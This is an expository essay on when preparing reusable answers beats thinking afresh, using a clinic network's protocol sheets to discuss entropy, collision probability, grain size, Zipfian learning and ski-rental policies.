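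The crossover is less sharp when signs are rare, because a rare sign contributes much more surprisal when present than when absent. If each sign is present in 10% of patients, these contributions are 3.3 bits and 0.15 bits. Coverage with a million patients is then 96% for 14 signs (6.6 bits), 46% for 28 signs (13.1 bits) and 2% for 56 signs (26.3 bits). The middle of the transition is again near the threshold, but the transition spans about 20 bits instead of 4. Twenty bits corresponds to a millionfold change in the number of patients, so "sharp" means only that the transition is narrow compared with H.

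Each sign doubles the size of the compiled tables that Heckerman and colleagues studied, but a rare sign adds less than one bit of entropy. A sign present in 10% of patients adds less than half a bit, which raises the required number of patients by about 38%.

### Testing independence on real diseases

Medical conditions are an obvious place to look for features that are not independent. *Association of biochemical indicators with multimorbidity in 19,624 older adult individuals*, a study of a district in Jinhua, China, reports how common each of 15 chronic conditions was and how many conditions people with a given disease had on average, which allows a rough test of independence. The average person had 2.15 conditions, and 7% of people had cataracts. If conditions were independent, people with cataracts would have an average of 3.08 conditions, which is cataracts plus the usual 2.15 − 0.07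 = 2.08 others.

| Condition | Share of people | Average number of conditions if independent | Average number observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 82% | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Fatty liver | 47% | 2.68 | 2.82 |
| Lipid abnormalities | 42% | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Diabetes | 20% | 2.95 | 2.94 |
| Cataracts | 7% | 3.08 | 3.33 |
| Heart disease | 7% | 3.08 | 3.16 |

The two columns are close. The study takes the higher averages for cataracts and heart disease as a sign that these conditions occur in more complex patterns, but most of the difference would appear even if conditions were independent, because people with a rare condition usually have the common ones as well. If the seven most common conditions were independent, 3.7% of people would have none of them, and 3.5% actually had none of the 15.

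Fatty liver and lipid abnormalities seem to occur together. But even if an association between them explained the whole excess in their rows, it would reduce the entropy by only about 0.05 bits, out of about 4.5 for the seven most common conditions. Averages can hide associations that cancel out, so the test is weak evidence for independence. Still, it suggests that a planner for this population could add up the entropies of single conditions without much error.

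However, that study included only older adults, while the clinics treat people of all ages. Many conditions become more likely with age, so they are correlated across the whole caseload. Suppose each of the 14 signs is still present in 40% of patients overall, but in 10% of the younger half and 70% of the older half, and that the signs are independent within each half. The entropy of the combinations then falls from 13.6 bits to 10.4, and coverage with a million patients rises from 49% to 77%.

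So correlation helps the network here, but it also makes entropy a worse guide. The entropy is 10.4 bits, almost 3 bits below the threshold. The effective number of types would therefore suggest that protocols cover practically everyone, but 23% of patients remain uncovered. Surprisal averages 7.6 bits for the young and 13.3 for the old, and protocols cover 96% of the young but only 58% of the old. Adding more signs of this kind would move the two averages further apart. The crossover comes at about 19,000 patients in total for the young and about a million for the old. The network would forecast better by computing a separate entropy for each group.

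Surprisal varies widely among patients in English hospital records. *Multimorbidity combinations, costs of hospital care and potentially preventable emergency admissions* found 63,124 different combinations of conditions among patients with more than one condition in 2017/2018, out of more than 268 million possible. Its percentages imply about 2.7 million such patients, or about 42 per combination. But 6.4% of them had only diabetes and hypertension, which gives that combination a surprisal of 4 bits, while a combination found in a single patient would have a surprisal of 21 bits.

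Even when a pair of conditions is common, few patients have only that pair. *A practice-based analysis of combinations of diseases in patients* aged 65 or older reports that 94% of those with hypertension and osteoarthritis had additional problems. A protocol written for exactly those two conditions would therefore fit about one in 17 of these patients. The study concludes that guidelines for combinations of diseases will be of limited use, partly because each combination is rare.

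### The chance that two decisions match

Another measure of spread is the *collision probability*, C, the chance that two patients picked at random have the same complaint. Both have complaint i with probability p_i², so

C = Σ p_i²

Many fields have rediscovered this quantity under different names (Busa-Fekete and Syed, 2025, *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability*). Ecologists call it the Simpson index and use it to measure species diversity, while economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure competition between firms. The negative of its logarithm is the *Rényi entropy of order 2*, which is never greater than H and equals H when all types are equally common.

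The two 10-bit caseloads have very different collision probabilities. The even caseload's is 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits of Rényi entropy, while the lopsided caseload's is almost exactly 1 in 4, or 2 bits. Nearly all the matches in the lopsided caseload come from the common complaint.

Collision probability doesn't determine coverage either. Four equally common complaints also have a collision probability of 1 in 4, but protocols for them would cover all patients instead of half. The even caseload has far fewer matches than the lopsided one but twice the coverage. Rare types hardly affect C, so C is a poor guide to how many patients have them.

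C does provide a minimum for coverage. It is also the average, over patients, of the probability of each patient's complaint. For uncovered patients, that probability is below n\*/N. For covered patients, it is at most √C, because the square of the largest probability is one of the terms in C. Coverage is therefore at least √C − (n\*/N)/√C. This minimum is 49.98% for the lopsided caseload and less than 3% for the even one, while entropy gives a minimum of 25% for both. A planner who knows both C and the entropy can use the higher minimum.

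The main advantage of C is that the network can estimate it from a short log by counting the pairs of patients with matching complaints and dividing by the total number of pairs. A complaint that appears m times contributes m(m − 1)/2 matching pairs. A log of 1,000 patients has 499,500 pairs, of which about 488 would match in the even caseload, with a typical error of 22, or less than 5%.

The method finds this many matches because it compares every patient with every other. Busa-Fekete and Syed note that previous methods used a number of pairs only proportional to the number of samples. Splitting 1,000 patients from the even caseload into 500 separate pairs would give only about a 39% chance of finding a match. Comparing all pairs makes the errors harder to analyse, since each patient appears in many pairs.

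Entropy is much harder to estimate from a short log because it depends heavily on types that the log barely samples. Among 1,000 patients from the lopsided caseload, about 500 would have the common complaint, and nearly all the others would have a complaint that no other patient in the sample has. Treating these frequencies as the true probabilities would give an entropy of about 5.5 bits, when the correct value is 10.

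The smaller C is, the longer the log must be. According to *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020), the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows as 1/√C. *Practical Estimation of Renyi Entropy* (2020) gives a formula with explicit constants. The formula requires about 7,900 patients from the lopsided caseload and 126,000 from the even one for 95% confidence that the estimate is within 10% of the true value. These numbers are higher than is usually necessary, since 1,000 patients would usually be enough for the even caseload.

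With k possible types, C is at least 1/k, so the log never needs more than a constant multiple of √k entries. Skórski (2026) proves in *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Rényi Entropy* that no other method beats counting matches by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Estimating Shannon's entropy takes on the order of k/log k samples. For a million types, ignoring constants, that is about 72,000 samples, compared with 1,000 for counting matches.

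The clinics could estimate C without pooling their patients' records. In the method that Busa-Fekete and Syed propose, each participant combines their item with a random number, uses a shared formula to turn the result into +1 or −1, and sends only that value. Two participants with the same item and the same random number always send the same value, while others agree only by chance. The more often items match, the further the total tends to be from zero, so a central server can estimate the collision probability from the totals.

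## What counts as the same decision, and how far one lesson carries

The clinics can treat sore throats as one type of case, as two, or as many, with a separate sheet for every combination of age, fever and allergy. The network defines these types itself, so it partly chooses how repetitive its caseload is.

Merging two patient types spreads the work of developing a protocol over more patients, but the shared protocol fits each type less well, so the amortization gap widens. Splitting a type has the opposite effects.

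### Choosing a grain size

To compare fine types with coarse ones, let g be the average amortization gap per patient, expressed in minutes of a doctor's time. If k protocols together cover everyone, the total cost is

kF + N(a + g)

and the break-even count becomes F/(s − g).

Suppose the network can write either 200 coarse protocols with a gap of 4 minutes or 2,000 fine ones with a gap of 1 minute. The table gives the total time in millions of minutes.

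| Patients | Thinking afresh | 200 coarse protocols | 2,000 fine protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | 11 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 million | 110 | 50.2 | 22 |

The 1,800 extra protocols take 1.8 million minutes to write and save 3 minutes per patient, so the fine protocols are better once there are more than 600,000 patients. Two networks that treat the same diseases could therefore be right to count different numbers of types, depending on how many patients they have.

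A fine protocol breaks even after about 111 uses and a coarse one after about 167, because the fine one does less harm. But each fine protocol is used a tenth as often, so if patients divide evenly among the types, the fine set breaks even at about 222,000 patients in total, compared with about 33,000 for the coarse set.

The network should use finer types for common complaints than for rare ones. Suppose that splitting a protocol in two takes 1,000 minutes and reduces its gap by half a minute per patient. The split saves 2,500 minutes for a complaint with 5,000 patients, but only 250 for a complaint with 500.

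How quickly the gap narrows depends on how many features of the patient matter. Suppose that the right treatment depends on m features that vary continuously, such as age, weight and temperature, and that the harm grows with the square of the distance between the patient and the case the sheet's writers had in mind. Halving that distance on every feature reduces the harm to a quarter but takes 2^m times as many sheets. The gap with k sheets is then G/k^(2/m), where G is the gap with a single sheet. The number of sheets that minimises the total cost is

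k = (2NG / (mF))^(m/(m+2))

For a million patients and a G of 8 minutes, this gives the following results.

| Features that matter | Protocols | Writing (minutes) | Harm (equivalent minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25,000 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 89 | 89,000 | 89,000 |
| 10 | 468 | 470,000 | 2.34 million |

At the best grain size, the ratio of writing time to harm is 2 to m. With one feature, the network can make the gap negligible. With ten, it has to accept a gap of more than 2 minutes per patient, because finer sheets would take more time to write than they would save by reducing harm.

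The semi-amortised models that Amos describes narrow the gap in another way, by improving the prepared answer for each case. This raises the reuse cost, a, so it is worthwhile if it reduces g by more than it adds to a. Yamaguti (2026), in *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps*, tested this on fractals, which a computer can draw by repeatedly applying a few geometric transformations. Finding transformations that produce a given picture is hard, and most methods search separately for each picture. Yamaguti trained a network to guess the transformations in one pass, then refined each guess. On a set of fractals from outside the network's training distribution, about a minute of refinement matched the average accuracy of an hour-long search, although the search was more accurate on most of the fractals.

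A network trained only to reproduce the pictures made better first guesses than one trained to match the true transformations, but its guesses led to worse final results after refinement. By analogy, a sheet for doctors to follow exactly may need to differ from one that tells them where to start thinking.

### Different problems with the same solution

When a problem repeats exactly, as in Michie's card index, the stored answer fits exactly. The next simplest case is when two problems differ but have the same solution. Chang, Upadhyay and colleagues (2015), in *Structural Learning with Amortized Inference*, found many such problems while training a program to label the people and places in a sentence and the relations between them. The program scores each possible label, and a solver then finds the combination with the highest total score that obeys a set of rules, for example that the "kill"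 relation can't link two places. The scores change throughout training, so the solver keeps receiving new problems, but it often returns a solution it has found before.

To save time, the program needs to recognise these cases without solving them. Chang and colleagues compare the new problem's scores with those of an earlier problem that had the same rules. If every label in the old solution scores at least as high as before, and every label outside it scores no higher, then no other combination can score higher than the old solution, so it is also the best one for the new problem. This check takes 0.04 milliseconds, while solving the problem takes about 2.

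The test has a tolerance for scores that move slightly in the wrong direction. With a higher tolerance, more problems count as the same.

| Tolerance | Problems sent to the solver | Time spent on these problems (seconds) | Final value of the training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 100% | 293 | 895.31 |
| 0 | 77% | 274 | 895.31 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 213 | 895.31 |
| 1 | 29% | 115 | 894.73 |
| 10 | 10% | 60 | 874.08 |

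A tolerance of 0.1 roughly halved the use of the solver without any visible loss. At a tolerance of 10, the training objective ended about 2% away from its proper value, but the trained program did almost as well on new sentences. Its score for labelling people and places fell from 87.69 to 87.34, and its score for relations rose from 47.55 to 47.83. The choice of grain size should depend on the loss in the final result, which can be much smaller than the loss in an intermediate step.

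A guaranteed limit on the gap can also be far larger than the gaps seen in practice. With a tolerance of 0.1, Chang and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that a reused solution scores at least about half as high as the best one. The worst reused solution they observed scored 99.96% as high. A planner who relied on the guarantee would have chosen a much finer grain than necessary.

The best tolerance can change during a task. Rough answers are good enough early in training because the model will still change. Chang and colleagues also tried starting with a tolerance of 10, reducing it to 0.1 once training had settled, and finishing with exact solutions. With this schedule, the program sent 24% of problems to the solver and reached almost exactly the proper objective.

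### Stored control laws

Sometimes one stored formula gives a different answer for each situation, and every answer is exactly right. Engineers use such formulas in *model predictive control*, which runs equipment such as chemical plants. At each moment, the controller predicts how the plant will respond to possible sequences of actions, finds the best sequence that stays within limits such as those on temperature and pressure, takes the first action, and repeats. Doing this computation at decision time can be too slow for a fast-moving machine.

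If the plant's behavior and limits are linear and the cost function is quadratic, the plant's possible states divide into regions. Within each region, the same limits are binding and one linear formula gives the best action. Each region is therefore a natural decision type with no amortization gap, even though the best action varies from state to state.

*Explicit model predictive control* works out the formula for every region in advance, so the controller only has to find the plant's current region and apply its formula. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of limits. Twenty limits, each binding or not, have about a million combinations, though many may be impossible. *Partial enumeration* stores only the regions the plant visits most often. When the plant enters another region, the controller computes an answer, possibly a rougher one if time is short, and can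 add the region to its table.

### Reusing part of an answer

Two problems with different solutions may share a step. Gershman and Goodman tested whether people reuse such steps by asking them questions about an army whose enemy is bribing its officers. The general defects with probability 0.5. Everyone else defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal.

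The easier question was whether an officer had defected, given what two of his subordinates had done. The harder question was whether the general had defected, given what the same two subordinates and another officer had done. People can answer the harder question by first answering the easier one, to work out how likely it is that the subordinates' own officer defected.

If people reuse their earlier answer, any error in it should carry over. If both subordinates and the other officer defected, the correct answers are 84% for the officer and 80% for the general. Someone who wrongly answers 70% to the easier question and then reuses that answer correctly will answer 76% to the harder one.

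In the first experiment, 146 people answered six questions, giving a guess and a confidence rating for each. Half saw the easier question before the harder one, and half saw it after. Gershman and Goodman used each person's answer to the easier question to predict their answer to the harder one. The correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.28 when the easier question came first and −0.11 when it came later, and the negative correlation could easily be chance. As a control, they made the same prediction for a question that had the same structure but no easier version among the others, and found no correlation in either order. The result is therefore unlikely to have arisen only because some people give more extreme answers than others.

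A correlation of 0.28 is weak, but reuse might not produce a much stronger one. In the example, an error of 14 percentage points in the first answer changes the second by only 4 points, so a little carelessness with the confidence slider could hide much of the effect.

In the second experiment, another 134 people answered the same questions as quickly as they could, without rating their confidence. Gershman and Goodman took the 103 who chose the likelier answer to the harder question and compared their time on it with their time on the control question. The harder question's speed advantage was larger among people who had seen the easier one first, and was clearly different from zero only in that group. This suggests that people save time by reusing a step. We can't calculate a break-even count from this experiment because it didn't measure any extra effort that went into remembering the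 answer.

In these experiments, both questions shared an identical step. *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) reports an experiment on whether people also reuse answers when the situation changes. For example, participants estimated how likely a scene with a sink was to contain an object whose name starts with T, and their estimates were higher when the question mentioned typical examples, such as a table, a towel or a toilet. The participants then answered a similar question about a scene with either a counter, which suggests much the same surroundings as a sink, or a sidewalk, which doesn't.

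The raised estimates carried over clearly to similar scenes but not to dissimilar ones, though the difference between the two effects was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Naming unlikely examples, such as a trumpet, lowered the first answers but had no detectable effect on later ones. So people may well judge how far an earlier answer applies, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do. The raised estimates were also biased, and a reasoner who started each question from scratch would not have carried that bias into later answers.

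### Does each new type take as much work as the last?

In the basic model, every type takes F minutes to prepare, however many others the network has already prepared. This is a good assumption when the answers are unrelated facts. Someone who knows the birthdays of a thousand people still has to learn the next person's separately.

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman uses this idea to explain why accurate learning systems memorise individual examples. If data come from many small groups, a large share of the groups may appear only once in the training data. Some later cases will come from those groups, so a learner that ignores its single examples will do worse on them. It has no way to separate the single examples that represent a group from errors in advance, so it does best to memorise both. In the records of 1,000 patients discussed earlier, 60 complaints appeared once, and about 4%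 of new patients would have one of them. If nothing else in the records helps with those complaints, ignoring them would mean mishandling up to 4% of patients. Memorising them is worthwhile only because recording a single answer takes so little work, and they would not justify protocols that take 1,000 minutes each.

Experiments with artificial agents show how little can carry over from common cases to rare ones. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built several simulated worlds in which some situations are much more common than others. One has 20 maps with 20 objects each, and in every episode the agent has to reach a particular object. Nothing moves between episodes, so the agent can succeed by memorising a route for each map and object. The frequencies of maps and of target objects each follow a Zipf law with an exponent of 2, so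 the most common pair of map and object makes up 39% of training episodes, while the 16 pairs with the four rarest objects on each of the four rarest maps together make up about one in 18,000.

A standard agent succeeded in 85% of episodes drawn from the training mixture. When all pairs were equally common, its success rate fell to 69%, and on the 16 rarest pairs it was 24%. Even failing every episode with those 16 pairs would have lowered the training score by only about 0.005 percentage points.

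In another of these worlds, the agent had to lift one of three objects in a room, drawn from a set of 50. It scored close to 100% on the training mixture but 59% on the ten rarest objects, where choosing at random would score 33%. Chan and colleagues suspected that agents might make the imbalance worse by choosing what to explore, so they compared an agent with an ordinary image classifier on a simpler task with the same objects. The two scored 66% and 64% on rare objects, so the agent's choices don't seem to be the main problem. Changes to the training method helped only modestly. For example, training the agent to also reconstruct what it sees raised its score on the 16 rarest pairs from 24% to 29%.

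Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) tried a different remedy in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*. They added a separate memory that preferentially keeps unusual experiences. Because their computing power was limited, they used a smaller version of the world of maps, with 10 maps and 10 objects.

| | Training mixture | All pairs equally common | Rarest pairs |
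|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 88.3% | 41.1% | 0% |
| With a plain memory | 92.9% | 51.2% | 25.0% |
| With a memory for unusual experiences | 98.5% | 66.3% | 25.2% |

The rarest group contains only four pairs, the two rarest objects on each of the two rarest maps. A score of 25% therefore probably means the agent had learned one pair and failed on the other three. In further tests with different settings, the scores were all close to 0%, 25% or 50%, which also suggests that the agent learned these pairs one at a time. The preference for unusual experiences helped with moderately rare pairs, but on the rarest ones it added almost nothing over a plain memory.

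These results show that practice on common cases wasn't an adequate substitute for practice on rare ones, at least in worlds where knowing one route is little help in finding another. They don't show that every type takes equally long to learn, because the agents had very little practice on rare cases. Chan and colleagues note that the agents do substantially better when all cases are equally common in training.

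### Shared structure

When answers follow a pattern, preparing an answer for one type of case can make answers for other types quicker to prepare, or make preparing them unnecessary. A formula for adjusting a drug's dose to body weight takes some work to establish, but it then covers every weight, including those no patient has had yet. A table with a separate entry for each weight covers only the weights someone thought to include.

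The benefit can be large when situations are combinations of features. With 30 independent signs, each present in 40% of patients, the network would need about 59 billion patients before a separate protocol for every combination became worthwhile. But if each sign calls for its own adjustment to the treatment, whatever other signs the patient has, the network needs only 30 instructions, which take 30,000 minutes to write at 1,000 minutes each. If every pair of signs also needs its own instruction, there are 435 more, and the total is 465,000 minutes. Either set would be worth writing for a million patients if doctors could combine the instructions quickly. The number of combinations determines the work only if every combination needs an unrelated treatment.

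A third task from Chan and colleagues gives some evidence that agents can combine lessons in this way. The agent had to put a named object on one of two pieces of furniture. It practised lifting all 50 objects, but practised putting only with the ten most common. It succeeded 49% of the time with the ten rarest objects, which it had never practised putting anywhere, compared with about 17% for choosing at random among three objects and two destinations. The agent had evidently carried over much of what it had learned about putting. It may have failed largely because it had trouble recognising rare objects, since it did only moderately well at lifting them in the simpler task.

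How far a lesson carries also depends on what changes. Yamaguti found that the trained network kept its advantage when fractals were reflected or rendered differently, but the advantage weakened when their structure was new. A planner who tested only reflections would overestimate how many kinds of fractal one round of training can handle.

The quantization model of neural scaling, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, describes a middle position. As in the theories mentioned earlier, the network learns the most common things first, but it learns separate units of knowledge, called quanta, instead of whole tasks. One quantum can help in many situations, so there may be far fewer quanta than situations. But each quantum still takes up some capacity, so there is a tail of rare quanta instead of a tail of rare situations. To apply the earlier formulas, we would need the Zipf exponent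 of the quanta, which may differ from that of the situations.

### Errors of a limited learner

A learner can train a single function for all types instead of storing a separate answer for each. Adding a type then takes no extra space, but the types compete for the function's limited capacity. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) uses this competition to explain why people reasoning about probabilities give too little weight in some settings to what was likely before they saw the evidence, and in others to the evidence itself.

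According to the theory, the brain learns a function that takes a question and returns approximate probabilities for the possible answers. Learning adjusts the function to minimise

Σ P(q) × D(q)

where P(q) is how often question q comes up and D(q) measures how far the function's answer to q is from the correct one. The sum is an average amortization gap. Since each gap counts in proportion to the question's frequency, a function that can't answer everything well will be more accurate on common questions than on rare ones.

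Dasgupta's thesis describes simulations of the theory with small neural networks. The task comes from experiments in which people see balls drawn from one of two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue, and judge which urn they came from. When the evidence favored one urn by more than about 150 to 1, a network with only two internal units gave almost the same answer however strong the evidence was. A network with eight units gave nearly perfect answers, so the errors came from limited capacity.

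The errors also depended on which questions were common. Dasgupta trained another two-unit network on draws, 90% of which contained roughly equal numbers of red and blue balls. The network answered these questions well, but because cautious answers had nearly always been right in training, its answers stayed between about 27% and 73% even when the evidence for one urn was overwhelming.

People's errors show a similar pattern. In an experiment by Griffin and Tversky, people judged from the results of several spins whether a coin was biased towards heads or tails. They used the proportion of heads fairly well, giving it a weight of 0.81 where 1 would be correct, but gave the number of spins a weight of only 0.31. Dasgupta's network gave the proportion a weight of 0.67 and the number of spins 0.48. The proportion accounts for more of the variation in the correct answers, so a learner with little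 capacity gains more by attending to it. The network matches people only qualitatively, and its size isn't an estimate of anything in the brain. A new experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues provides stronger support. Changing the mixture of questions changed which of the two kinds of information people underused.

Minimising the average gap can leave a very large gap for a rare type. If one patient in 10,000 has a complaint that the shared protocol handles badly, and the harm is equivalent to 500 minutes, the average rises by only 0.05 minutes. The network may still want to handle that complaint separately, because the harm to those patients far exceeds the 10 minutes the protocol saves.

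### The break-even condition for one more type

When types share work, F has to be replaced by the *marginal* preparation cost, the extra work that one more type requires given what the network has already prepared. If we call this ΔP, type i is worth adding when

N × p_i × (s − g_i) + b_i > ΔP

Here g_i is the amortization gap for that type, and b_i is the new protocol's effect on all other types. The effect b_i is positive if the protocol also helps doctors handle similar complaints, and negative if it makes existing protocols harder to find or, in a shared network, less accurate.

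Suppose a complaint has 40 patients and its protocol has no gap. If the protocol would save 400 minutes in total, it is not worth spending 1,000 minutes to write, but it is worth 250 minutes if the doctors can adapt an existing sheet in that time. Spending 1,000 minutes would be worthwhile if the protocol also saved 1 minute on each of 700 patients with related complaints, bringing the total saving to 1,100 minutes.

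Creating the shared structure may itself take time. In the caseload with a million types and a Zipf exponent of 1, 695 protocols cover 49% of patients. Suppose the network could first spend 500,000 minutes on a manual of common procedures, after which each protocol would take 250 minutes to write instead of 1,000. The break-even count would fall to 25, about 2,780 protocols would be worth writing, and coverage would rise to 59%. Total time, including the manual, would fall from about 6.7 million minutes to 6.3 million. A network that considered complaints one at a time would never write the manual, because no single protocol could justify it.

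Shared structure can change the crossover far more than this. Suppose preparing k types takes F × k^θ minutes, where θ is 1 if every type takes the same work and less than 1 if later types take less. For a million patients who divide evenly among 100,000 types, preparing every type takes 100 million minutes if θ is 1 but about 316,000 if θ is 0.5. Lowering θ from 1 to 0.5 also raises the number of types at which preparing and thinking afresh take the same time, from 10,000 to 100 million. Most of those types would never come up among a million patients, but preparing for them would take almost no extra work, just as a dosing formula covers additional weights with almost no extra work.

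A network could estimate θ by recording how long its protocols take to write. If the first 1,000 take ten times as long in total as the first 100, θ is about 1 over that range. If they take about three times as long, it is about 0.5. The estimate may not hold for rarer complaints, which may have less in common with the others, so the network should also time some of their protocols before assuming that the rest will be quick.

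To find out how much protocol sheets help with complaints they weren't written for, the network could write sheets for 80 of 100 complaints and give them to doctors treating patients with the other 20. Comparing these doctors with colleagues who have no sheets would show how much time the sheets save and how much harm they do. After adding new sheets, the network would also have to recheck the original 80 complaints, in case the additions had made the old sheets slower to find. It should report all results separately for common and rare complaints, since an agent can score 85% overall while failing three times out of four on the rarest cases.

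## Deciding when frequencies are unknown or answers expire

Whether a protocol is worth writing depends on how many patients will have the complaint, which nobody knows when the complaint is new. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't help, because it doesn't show how many more patients will have a particular complaint. The network may waste 1,000 minutes if it writes a protocol at once and the complaint never returns, or spend 100,000 extra minutes if it never writes one and 10,000 patients turn out to have the complaint.

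Computer scientists call this the *ski-rental problem*. A skier who doesn't know how many days she will ski can rent skis each day or buy them once. According to *Higher-dimensional Golden Section, Generalized Fibonacci Sequence, and Multiple Online Leasing* (2026), the problem first came up in work on snoopy caching, which keeps several processors' copies of the same data up to date, and got its name from a paper by Karp. For the clinics, renting means thinking afresh about each patient, which takes 10 minutes longer than following a protocol, and buying means writing the protocol.

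### Waiting for the hundredth patient

Suppose the doctors think afresh about the first 99 patients with a complaint, and the network writes the protocol when the hundredth arrives. If fewer than 100 patients come, the network never writes the protocol, which is the best choice in hindsight. If 100 or more come, the best choice would have been to write it at the start, which takes 1,000 minutes. The network instead spends 990 minutes on thinking and 1,000 on writing, ignoring the 1 minute that each patient takes under any policy. It therefore spends at most 1.99 times as long as it would have with perfect foresight. This worst-case ratio is called the *competitive ratio*.

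No other fixed waiting point has a lower ratio. The MIT course notes *Competitive Analysis* (2006) prove this by finding the worst moment for the skier to stop skiing. Writing the protocol for the 50th patient, or waiting until the 200th, can take the network about three times as long as the best choice. If no more patients come, it spends 1,490 minutes instead of 500 in the first case and 2,990 instead of 1,000 in the second.

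The network can follow this policy for each complaint separately. It then uses at most 1.99 times the best amount for each complaint, and therefore also in total, even when the frequencies are unknown. *Runtime Optimization of Join Location in Parallel Data Management Systems* (2017) applies the same policy to each item of stored data, where programs request some items far more often than others.

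With a heavy tail, the loss from waiting is much smaller than the guarantee suggests. In the example with a million complaints and a Zipf exponent of 1, waiting adds 990 minutes for each of the 695 worthwhile protocols, which raises the total from about 6.7 million minutes to 7.4 million. The doctors spend most of those minutes on rare complaints, which they would have to think through even if they knew every frequency. When cases are spread evenly over 1,000 complaints, waiting raises the total from 2 million minutes to 3 million.

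### Random timing

The worst case occurs when patients stop coming just after the network has written the protocol. Karlin, Manasse and colleagues showed in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* (1990) that choosing at random when to write it lowers the ratio on average. The network picks a point among the first 100 patients, with later points more likely than earlier ones, so that the hundredth is about 2.7 times as likely as the first. The expected extra time is then e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the best possible, however many patients come, as long as that number doesn't depend on the random choice. Karlin and colleagues also proved that no policy can guarantee a lower ratio.

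Even a single toss of a weighted coin helps. In a version from the MIT notes, the network would have about a 40% chance of writing the protocol when the 50th patient arrives, and would otherwise wait until the 100th. This lowers the ratio to 1.79.

A better guarantee can still give a worse result on a real caseload. For a complaint with 30 patients, the fixed policy takes 300 extra minutes, which is the best possible, while random timing averages about 475. Over the whole caseload with a million complaints, random timing would take about 10.1 million minutes, compared with 7.4 million for the fixed policy. This is because random timing occasionally leads the network to write a protocol for a complaint that has come up only once or twice, and well over 100,000 complaints are that rare.

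Experience can improve the timing if similar episodes recur. In the computer programs that motivated Karlin and colleagues, runs of activity varied greatly between programs but little within each one. They proved that if run lengths follow a fixed distribution, a policy can estimate the best waiting point from past runs and eventually come within a factor of 1.58 of perfect foresight.

Using only the latest run guarantees a total within a factor of 3 of the total with perfect foresight. Suppose each winter's strain of flu needs a new protocol. If last winter's strain affected more than 100 patients, the network writes this winter's protocol for the first patient. Otherwise, it waits for the hundredth. Writing too early can waste up to 1,000 minutes, but it happens only after a winter that would have taken at least 1,000 extra minutes even with perfect foresight. The total waste therefore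 can't exceed the total extra time needed with perfect foresight.

### Forecasts

A good forecast can beat all these policies, but following it blindly removes the guarantee. If the network expects 90 patients, decides never to write a protocol, and then sees 5,000, it spends 50,000 extra minutes instead of 1,000. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 paper) proposes a compromise, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that adjusts how far to trust the forecast. If the forecast is 100 patients or more, the network writes the protocol early, at patient number 100λ. Otherwise it waits until patient number 100/λ. The ratio is at most 1 + λ if the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ however wrong it is.

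| λ | Forecast of 100 or more: write at patient | Forecast below 100: write at patient | Ratio if right | Ratio if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trust) | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

Several later papers proved that this tradeoff is the best possible, among them *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020).

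Kumar and colleagues also ran simulations in which skis cost as much as 100 days of rent, matching the clinics' break-even count. The skier was equally likely to ski for any number of days from 1 to 400. With λ at 0.5, the policy did better on average than random timing without forecasts, even when its forecasts had a standard error of 200 days.

Three-quarters of these skiers ski for more than 100 days, but most of the clinics' complaints affect only a few patients. With errors that large, the network would forecast at least 100 patients for about 31% of the complaints that have only one. If it followed the forecasts blindly, it would write tens of thousands of useless protocols. With λ at 0.5, it would not write a protocol for any complaint with fewer than 50 patients.

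Forecasting a single number also discards useful information. Suppose a new complaint has an 80% chance of affecting 20 patients and a 20% chance of affecting 5,000. Going by the average of 1,016 patients, the network would write the protocol at once, which takes 1,000 minutes. If it waits for the 21st patient instead, it spends only 400 minutes on average, because it writes the protocol only if the complaint turns out to be common. Waiting for the hundredth patient takes 558 minutes on average.

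In *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, Kim and Fan (2026) calculate the best waiting point from a full set of probabilities like this. In case the probabilities are wrong, they keep the waiting point between 100λ and 100/λ. With λ at 0.5, the network in the example would write the protocol for the 50th patient, which raises the average from 400 to 458 minutes but keeps the worst-case ratio below 3.

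### Preparing from a prior or waiting for counts

Magarshak argues for preparing answers before any requests arrive if a model already gives the probability of each request, called a *prior*. Magarshak compares two stores, each with room for K answers. The first always holds the K answers with the highest prior probabilities. The second holds the answers users have requested most often so far. According to a theorem, the first store has the lower expected cost until the number of requests reaches some limit, and the two eventually converge.

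The counting store starts at a disadvantage because it can't contain an answer nobody has requested yet. Early counts can also rank types in the wrong order, especially near the store's cutoff, where the last type included is barely more common than the first one left out.

The proof overstates how long the advantage is guaranteed to last. It uses Markov's inequality to limit the chance that all K types come up early, but that inequality limits only the chance that they take a long time to come up. If the rarest type in the store has probability p, the chance that it is still missing is guaranteed to be at least one half only for the first 1/(2p) requests. The theorem's figure is K times larger. For the clinics' 695 protocols, p is one in 10,000, so the guarantee covers 5,000 patients instead of about 3.5 million.

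Magarshak also concludes that the advantage lasts longest when requests are nearly even and disappears quickly when the Zipf exponent is high. This conclusion is based only on the time needed to rank the types correctly, but the theorem depends on whichever of two limits comes first. In the clinics' case, the corrected limit is about 5,000 patients for any exponent, because the rarest worthwhile complaint always affects about one patient in 10,000.

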